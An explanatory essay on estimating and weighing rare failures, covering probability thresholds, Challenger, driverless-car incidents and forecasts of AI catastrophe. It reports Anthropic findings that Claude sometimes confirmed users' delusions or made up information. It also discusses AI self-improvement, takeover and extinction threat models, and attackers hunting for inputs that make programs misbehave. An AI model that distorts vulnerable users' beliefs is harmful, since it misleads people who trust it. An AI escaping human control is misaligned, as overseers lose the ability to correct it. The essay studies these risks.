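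No method produced examples close to the genuine ones without a lot of compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the examples remained unlike the genuine ones even when the researchers used more compute to choose the instruction. Training the model on genuine examples gave closer results, but it took about a million runs, many of them to find those genuine examples.

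In one example, the researchers used a prompt asking what "get sandbagged" means. In the rare cases when the model swore on its own, it gave a more or less normal definition that contained a swearword. When the researchers altered its internal activity to make it swear, it produced garbled syllables. A developer who saw only the garbled output might dismiss the failure as unrealistic, although the natural one could easily appear in a customer's chat.

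This result is also a reason to be cautious about Angell and colleagues' estimates, which rely on the same kind of alteration. Xun and colleagues found that the alteration worked for some behaviours and failed for others, and that methods that produced more faithful examples generally estimated probabilities better. Their main tests used one very small model and responses of at most 50 tokens, so the methods may rank differently on larger models. In a few trials on larger models, the methods that need little computation still produced unfaithful examples.

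### Rates in real conversations

Some harms are common enough for a company to count after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of three problems. Platformer converted those shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had then. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The last column assumes that the shares have not changed, which nobody has confirmed.

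| Sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI also warns that detecting such rare signs produces false positives. If a detector caught every user with signs of psychosis or mania but also flagged one in 1,000 other users, it would flag about ten people wrongly for every seven it flagged correctly.

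These are counts of people in difficulty, many of whom would have been in difficulty without a chatbot. Counting the model's failures also requires knowing how often it responds badly to them. OpenAI's automated test rated 91% of the new model's responses as acceptable in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations for being hard and says the error rates don't represent normal use, so multiplying the other 9% by 1.8 million people would not give the number of failures. The company estimates that unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in real use fell by 65%, but does not say from what level, so its figures don't show how often the model fails in this common situation.

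Anthropic researchers came closer to measuring the failure itself in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, they found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. They calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

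The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did. In 0.048% of conversations, or 48,000 a day at the same volume, the researchers found evidence that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it.

A rate of 0.076% can be measured by counting, without extrapolation, but only with a large sample. The 1.5 million conversations contained about 1,100 severe cases, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would have a 47% chance of containing none. Rates also differ widely between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including distortion of the user's values and actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. A company that tested its model mainly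 on programming questions would greatly underestimate the problem. Waiting for complaints would not help much either, because users gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

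## Weighing severity and deciding what is too improbable to plan for

A rare failure can matter more than a common one if it does enough harm. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis makes 26 million trips a year. A closing door bruises a passenger's hand on one trip in 100,000, or about five times a week. On one trip in a billion, a taxi stops on a railway crossing and derails a train, killing 100 people.

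doors: 26,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 260 minor injuries a year

derailments: 26,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 100 = 2.6 expected deaths a year

To compare the two, the company has to decide how many bruised hands are as bad as a death. The US Department of Transportation needs a similar figure to judge whether safety rules are worth their cost, and has counted a minor injury as 0.003 of a death. At that rate, the 260 injuries count as about 0.8 deaths, and the derailments are about three times as bad. But if the doors crushed fingers, which the department would probably class as a moderate injury worth 0.047 of a death, the injuries would count as about 12 deaths and the doors would be the bigger problem, even with both frequencies unchanged.

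The company's incident reports would give a very different impression. The company should expect about one derailment every 38 years, and has a 77% chance of having none in its first ten. Over those ten years, it will receive about 2,600 complaints about doors. If managers set priorities by counting complaints, they will fix the doors and leave the crossings as they are.

### How engineers set limits

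Engineers in several industries have rules for how rare a harmful event must be to be acceptable. One is the frequency-consequence curve. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed that regulators plot a nuclear reactor's possible accidents on a graph, with the size of the radioactive release along the bottom and the frequency up the side. They would then draw a downward-sloping line, and designers would have to keep every accident below it. Later versions put the number of deaths along the bottom.

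Choosing the slope of the line is a moral judgement. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold, the line allows the same expected harm from small accidents as from large ones. The line in a Dutch guideline for chemical plants is steeper. It allows an accident that kills at least 10 people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 only once in 10 million years. People who favour a steep line argue that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, because it can overwhelm hospitals or devastate a town. Critics object that dying in a disaster is no worse for the victim than dying alone, so a regulator who spends heavily on preventing disasters may let more people die in ordinary accidents.

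Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year at a single site. The taxi fleet's derailments are about 130 times as frequent as this limit allows. The comparison is rough, because a fleet that serves many cities is more like a whole industry than a single site.

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to improve a design that already meets it, even when an improvement would be cheap. British law therefore also requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The usual interpretation comes from a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

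Suppose a sensor would halve derailments, preventing an expected 1.3 deaths a year. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the sensor is worth £2.6 million a year. If it also considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, it should pay up to £7.8 million a year. It would have to buy a sensor that costs £1 million a year, but could refuse one that costs £50 million. This is a respectable way to dismiss a rare case, because the company has to at least write down figures that others can dispute. The weakness is that the company usually supplies the figures itself, and no statute defines "grossly".

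Aviation regulators set different limits for different degrees of harm:

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from accident rates. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, giving each failure a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. If a taxi trip takes 20 minutes,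 a chance of one in a billion per trip is three in a billion per hour, so the derailment risk would be three times the aviation limit.

Besides limiting how probable a failure may be, regulators require that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer believes it to be. The probability limits work only if manufacturers rate each failure's severity correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly correct it. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control after a faulty sensor triggered the system, and 346 people died. The failure belonged two categories higher, as catastrophic, where the probability limit is 10,000 times stricter.

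### Is any probability small enough to ignore?

Under all these rules, the more harm an event does, the rarer it has to be. A negligibility threshold, which philosophers call "de minimis", is instead a probability below which a decision-maker ignores a risk whatever its severity. In the 18th century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, reasoning that no such man worries about it.

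The practical argument for a threshold is that attention is finite. An engineer at the taxi company could spend years listing conceivable disasters, such as a meteorite hitting a car in a tunnel full of fuel tankers. That would leave less time for working on railway crossings, and even deciding that the meteorite isn't worth studying takes some time.

A more theoretical argument uses a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him tomorrow with a quintillion days of happy life. The man puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. Multiplying gives an expected gain of 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet, so someone who follows expected value should hand it over. If the man thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days. Anyone who described a big enough prize or disaster could control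 such a person's decisions, or stop any engineering project.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that it is rational to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, and puts his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. This lets him dismiss most Pascal's muggings. An engineer could not use it to dismiss the derailment, whose probability on a single trip is two million times the threshold. Under Buffon's threshold, the engineer could dismiss the derailment on any single trip, but also most of what the table above covers.

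Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson reject thresholds of every size in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Their main objection is that anyone can divide a risk into parts that each fall below the threshold, the same problem that arose with Koopman's heavy tail of rare surprises. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a machine is certain to kill someone at some second in the next four months, with every second equally likely. Four months contain about 10 million seconds, so the chance of a death at any particular second is about one in 10 million, and someone who applies the threshold to each second will ignore a death that is certain to happen.

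The natural reply is to apply the threshold to the total chance that somebody dies, not to each way of dying. But the total depends on how much activity it includes. The chance of the derailment is one in a billion on one trip, 2.6% over a year and about 23% over ten years. With a threshold of one in a million, the company would dismiss the derailment if it judged trips separately, but not if it judged its operations as a whole. It should judge them as a whole, since it chooses a design for the whole fleet.

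Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that ordinary people could not apply a threshold that avoided the first problem. To know that the ignored risks are small in total, someone has to identify them and add them up, which is the work the threshold was meant to avoid. Aviation regulators partly solve this by dividing the total risk they are willing to accept among an assumed number of possible failures, so a designer who splits one failure into ten should also split the allowance. The method still depends on a guess that there are about 100 possible catastrophic failures and not 10,000.

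Hayden Wilkinson goes further in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) and accepts that a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome can be better than a certain benefit. One of his arguments starts with an action that is certain to save one life, then repeatedly multiplies the probability of success by 0.99 and the number of lives saved by ten. Most people would say that a 99% chance of saving ten lives is better than certainly saving one, and that a 98% chance of saving a hundred is better still. After about 2,060 such steps, the probability is one in a billion and the number of lives has more than 2,000 digits. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than certainly saving one person.

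Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject either one of the steps or the assumption that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Setting a negligibility threshold means rejecting the step that crosses it, because a vast outcome counts in full just above the threshold and for nothing just below it. It is hard to see why a 1% change in probability should matter so much at the threshold and so little everywhere else.

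Defenders of thresholds can answer that many sensible rules have arbitrary boundaries, such as speed limits. Another answer is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, so that the mugger eventually has nothing more to offer. But near the cap, a disaster that kills two billion people counts as barely worse than one that kills a billion. A third answer is to believe bigger promises less. If the chance that the stranger is honest falls at least as fast as the promised reward rises, a larger promise doesn't make the offer more attractive. That seems right for strangers who claim magic powers, but it wouldn't apply to a disaster whose size follows from ordinary facts, such as the number of people on a train.

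None of these positions justifies ignoring the derailment. Wilkinson and Monton would both tell the taxi company to multiply probability by severity, and they disagree only about probabilities far smaller than any that engineers can estimate. A threshold is easier to defend as a way of saving time. The company can set aside the meteorite after a rough calculation, provided it applies the threshold to the fleet's total risk and reconsiders the case if the estimate changes.

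### When the estimate is less likely than a mistake

All these methods take the probability as given. But a very small probability nearly always comes from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The figure that matters for a decision is P(X):

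P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

That probability is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, the reader should still put the probability at about one in a million.

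One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the drugs they give. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly in rounding or copying. A team of engineers who check each other's work should make fewer errors, but it would have to do about a million times better than one in a thousand to support a figure of one in a billion by itself.

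An estimate of an event's probability can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal a mistake in the model, such as the assumption that no wave above a certain height would reach the Fukushima nuclear plant.

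If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, an error that matters will nearly always mean the real risk is higher, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. With a moderate estimate, such as 10%, the possibility of an error might raise or lower the figure, but usually not by much.

The second unknown in the formula, P(X | not A), is harder to estimate, and the result depends on it heavily. Suppose the taxi company has an argument that derailments happen once in a billion trips, with one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed. If the true rate in that case were one in a million trips, the combined estimate would be only two in a billion. That would double the expected deaths to 5.2 a year, which is an important increase but not a thousandfold one. The company would also discover the flaw quickly, because the fleet would have a derailment about every two weeks. It could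 stop the cars after the first derailment, which would kill 100 people. Nobody could correct the argument after a catastrophe that destroys everything, so the formula matters most for catastrophes of that kind.

Physicists faced this problem when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that at a conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of a theory. If there were one chance in a million that the physics was wrong, and one chance in a million of disaster if it was, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹², which is tiny but still 10²⁸ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

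A second safety argument helps a great deal if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Theory predicts that such small black holes would evaporate at once. Separately, cosmic rays have been striking planets and stars with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Two teams that use the same computer model don't provide this protection.

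### The Challenger shuttle

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. The answers ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lowest. Feynman pointed out that, at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

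The flight record could not have supported the managers' estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights. By the rule of three, that would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss, and the shuttle had made 24. The record was consistent with the engineers' estimate of one in 100, which gives a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The accident then strongly favored the engineers' estimate, under which a loss within the first 25 flights had a 22% chance, compared with 0.025% under the managers'. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle flights and lost two, or about one in 68.

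Managers had also misread the evidence from earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged O-rings several times without causing an accident, and NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. On one flight the gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion was three times as deep, so some officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion. If a bridge is supposed to carry a truck without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Each damaged ring was evidence that the engineers didn't understand the joint, and therefore that any argument for a tiny probability of failure was flawed.

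The night before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier of a catastrophe involving loss of life. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

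The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Some of these had taken place in warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The investigators later added the flights without damage. Of 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above, three had O-ring damage, whereas all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below did. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F (about −1°C) was at least 13%. The estimate is imprecise because it extrapolates far below the temperature of the coldest previous launch, but waiting for a warmer day would have been worthwhile even at a tenth of that risk.

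Price uses the accident to argue that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A frequency-consequence curve is based on essentially the same principle. Price adds that the burden of proof should be unequal, as in a criminal court, where wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly acquitting them. Before the launch, NASA officials in effect asked the engineers to prove that it was dangerous, when they should have asked the managers to prove that it was safe.

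### Are worries about an AI catastrophe like Pascal's mugging?

Price wrote about Challenger to discuss AI. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and focus on the harm AI does today. Price replied that governments can work on both, and that the journal lacked the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss the risk.

A warning about AI is like the mugger's promise only if its probability is tiny, and most published estimates are not tiny. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes the best-known forecasting exercise, a 2022 tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a separate 2023 survey in which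 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Most recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophes within five years in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Group | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
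| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The last row describes a much less extreme event, since a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.38%, is about one in 260. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, and 0.38% is 38,000 times as high. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, but anyone who sides with them has to show that the majority is wrong about AI, and comparing the risk to Pascal's mugging doesn't show that.

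In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everybody irresponsible. They usually assume that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster without human help, which he thinks nobody has demonstrated. He compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create a living cell from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists have made many of the components but still can't get them to keep each other going.

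The analogy is a reason to doubt that the process is imminent, but it can't justify a tiny probability. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Klainerman's argument rules out extinction this century, and would otherwise accept the AI researchers' 5%. The formula gives

P(extinction) = 0 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%

which is slightly more than the superforecasters' median. To get down to one in a million, the reader would have to be 99.998% sure. Arguments about what a new technology will never do have not usually earned that much confidence. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out, and it did so that July. One surprise does not discredit a group of forecasters, but it does show that informed people can underestimate progress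 in AI.

### Are the numbers unfounded?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different and stronger objection. They think nobody has a sound basis for assigning the probability any number, even a tiny one, and that governments should therefore not restrict AI because of such estimates.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar events in the past, as car insurers do, but no species has ever lost control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency falls as the size increases, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varied widely in the tournament. The upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was 12%, at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters' estimates.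 Shendruk (2026) makes the same complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, using the phrase "a hunch with a percent sign" for the kind of figure given by an Anthropic researcher, who had put the risk above 10% within a decade.

We can normally judge forecasters by their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for very rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million event as one in 100. Telling which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks ten-thousandfold for an entire career without anyone noticing.

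They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. This kind of selection certainly affects audiences. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began, ten times the median in the survey of researchers. But selection can also lower the estimates, since people who think a technology may kill everybody have a good reason not to build it.

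The objection is a convincing criticism of precise figures. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The objection is less convincing as a reason to do nothing, because an estimate of one in a million is as hard to justify as one of 5%. Price notes that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials, and that decision-makers often have to use rough judgements when postponing a decision is itself a choice. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers at least make it possible to hold forecasters to account. That works for predictions about AI's progress, but not for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

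How much precision a decision needs depends on the decision. Suppose some safety measure would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction, in a world of 8 billion people:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8 |
| 0.38% | 30,000 |
| 5% | 400,000 |

If the measure costs a few billion dollars, most governments would reject it on the first row's figures and accept it on those in the other two. To justify accepting it, they would need some reason to rule out the first row and evidence that the measure works, but they would not have to settle the dispute between superforecasters and AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If so, a higher probability of catastrophe would be a stronger reason to avoid restrictions. Their claim about restrictions needs evidence as much as any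 forecast does.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Price puts it on those who want to set the danger aside, because a mistake could be irreversible, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to limit other people's freedom, because a government should be able to justify its restrictions to the public. A government can fund research, test AI systems and prepare for emergencies without restricting anyone very much, so the two demands are compatible for such measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The demands conflict over more restrictive measures, such as stopping development. If the true probability is 10%, policies that would be worthwhile at any probability may be far too weak.

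Since 2024 the two sides have moved somewhat closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will change slowly enough to limit how quickly it has effects. They want society to rely on many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Williams, another sceptic, doubts that superintelligence is imminent. But he has found no decisive argument against it, and concludes that the possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

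Their disagreement with the people who worry most now depends largely on whether AI can take over the work of improving AI. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that treating AI as a normal technology is correct unless there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. Researchers can look for signs of self-improvement, which they can't do for extinction itself. The evidence so far is mixed. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But Williams reports the research organisation METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

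## Checking whether future use will differ from the record

An operating record can give the correct frequency for a case and still be a bad guide to next year. Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has met some dangerous situation once in 10 million trips. The company then opens a service on mountain roads, where the situation occurs once in 10,000 trips, and a tenth of its trips move there. The new frequency is

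0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

The case is now 100 times as common, although the software is the same and the counts were correct. A fleet that makes 26 million trips a year would average about 260 cases a year instead of two or three.

The old average could even have included some mountain roads. If one trip in 1,000 went that way and the situation never occurred anywhere else, the overall frequency would have been one in 10 million. A company can check for this by splitting its record by type of road before it expands. If the record contains enough mountain trips, an analyst can give them more weight, using the likelihood ratio that corrects a simulation for showing too many crashes. If it contains none, the company has to start a new count. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips on the new roads without a case, even if the fleet has made millions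 of trips elsewhere.

### Waymo on the freeway

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department considered the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Three had just driven into the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. Waymo, which says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating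 areas.

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash statistics, because the human benchmark behind the 82% reduction in injuries excludes freeways. The comparison therefore gave little information about how the cars would handle a freeway lane that a road crew had just closed. A wider operating domain is the easiest change to anticipate, because the company decides when to open a new type of road. It can list beforehand what the new roads have that the old ones lacked, and apply its existing estimates only to the old ones.

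By November, though, Waymo knew about the problem. Its cars had driven into freeway construction zones on May 18, and the department says the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective steps. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year. A company can set aside failures that came before a repair only once its cars have handled enough closures to show that the repair worked.

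### The pedestrian in Tempe

A car can also meet an unplanned situation without leaving its operating domain. On March 18, 2018, at about 10 p.m., an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber allowed testing on urban and rural roads, by day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour. The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

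The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
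| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the human operator during that second, but the car did not warn her that the delay had begun, and it hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

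The car had plenty of room to stop. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how abruptly it could brake.

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the crash. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The agency calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine when they seldom have to intervene.

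When people adapt to a machine in this way, its good record can become misleading. Suppose the software misses a pedestrian once in a million miles and the operator is looking away 1% of the time. If the two are independent, they happen together once in 100 million miles. If months of uneventful driving lead the operator to look away 34% of the time, they happen together once in about 3 million miles, with no change in the software. A company can detect this by measuring what people do around the machine. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but a recording helps only if somebody checks it.

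### Thousands of cars with the same software

Drivers in the United States have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the first federal investigation of Waymo's behaviour around buses began in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. Waymo said it had finished updating the software by November 17, and it filed a recall in December.

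On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had fixed the original defect, which could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Austin schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, and its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

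NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate, and the timing of the incidents is not enough to tell without mileage data. If the update halved the number of incidents per mile but the fleet drove four times as far, total incidents would still double.

Cars that run the same software share its errors, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of a school bus does not spread to other drivers. Suppose each car has a one in 1,000 chance of entering a closed freeway lane. If the errors were independent, the chance that three particular cars would all enter the same closure would be one in a billion. If all three respond to the same cones in the same way, the chance is close to one in 1,000. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but shared software makes large groups of errors far more likely.

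Shared software also makes a clean record less informative, because a thousand cars passing the same kind of bus provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests. The warning signs are one software version throughout the fleet, one supplier of maps, or one event, such as a power cut, that affects many cars at once. Shared software also has a large advantage, since a successful update repairs every car.

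### What the driving failures say about dismissing trolley cases

The cars should have braked for the woman, waited for the bus and stayed out of the closure. None of these failures was a trolley case, because no car had to choose a victim. A rule for trolley cases would not have saved the woman, even if Uber's engineers had spent 2017 perfecting one. Chatham's remark about mistakes made a few seconds earlier fits the Tempe crash almost exactly.

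The failures are a reason to doubt engineers' confident predictions about what their cars will encounter. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so Uber cannot have had good evidence that its cars would seldom encounter people doing so. School buses and roadworks are common too. When a company has left out or mishandled something that common, its claim that a much stranger situation will never arise needs more support than its engineers' impressions.

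Three known failures can't show how often such claims are wrong, because regulators investigate situations that went badly, and dismissed cases that never came up go unreported. Uber's car was also an early test vehicle that its developers expected to make errors.

### When something searches for the rare case

In all the driving examples, the cars met the difficult situation by chance, but someone who wants a machine to fail can look for such situations. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Anyone judging from millions of miles of ordinary driving would have thought this practically never happens.

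MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a more extreme example. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them, or one in 10²³⁰⁰, make it misbehave. A computer trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might.

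If people may search for bad inputs deliberately, how often those inputs occur in ordinary use hardly matters. The developer needs to know whether any exist, how hard they are to find, and whether anyone would gain from finding one. A system is especially exposed if strangers can easily try again after every failure and publish whatever works.

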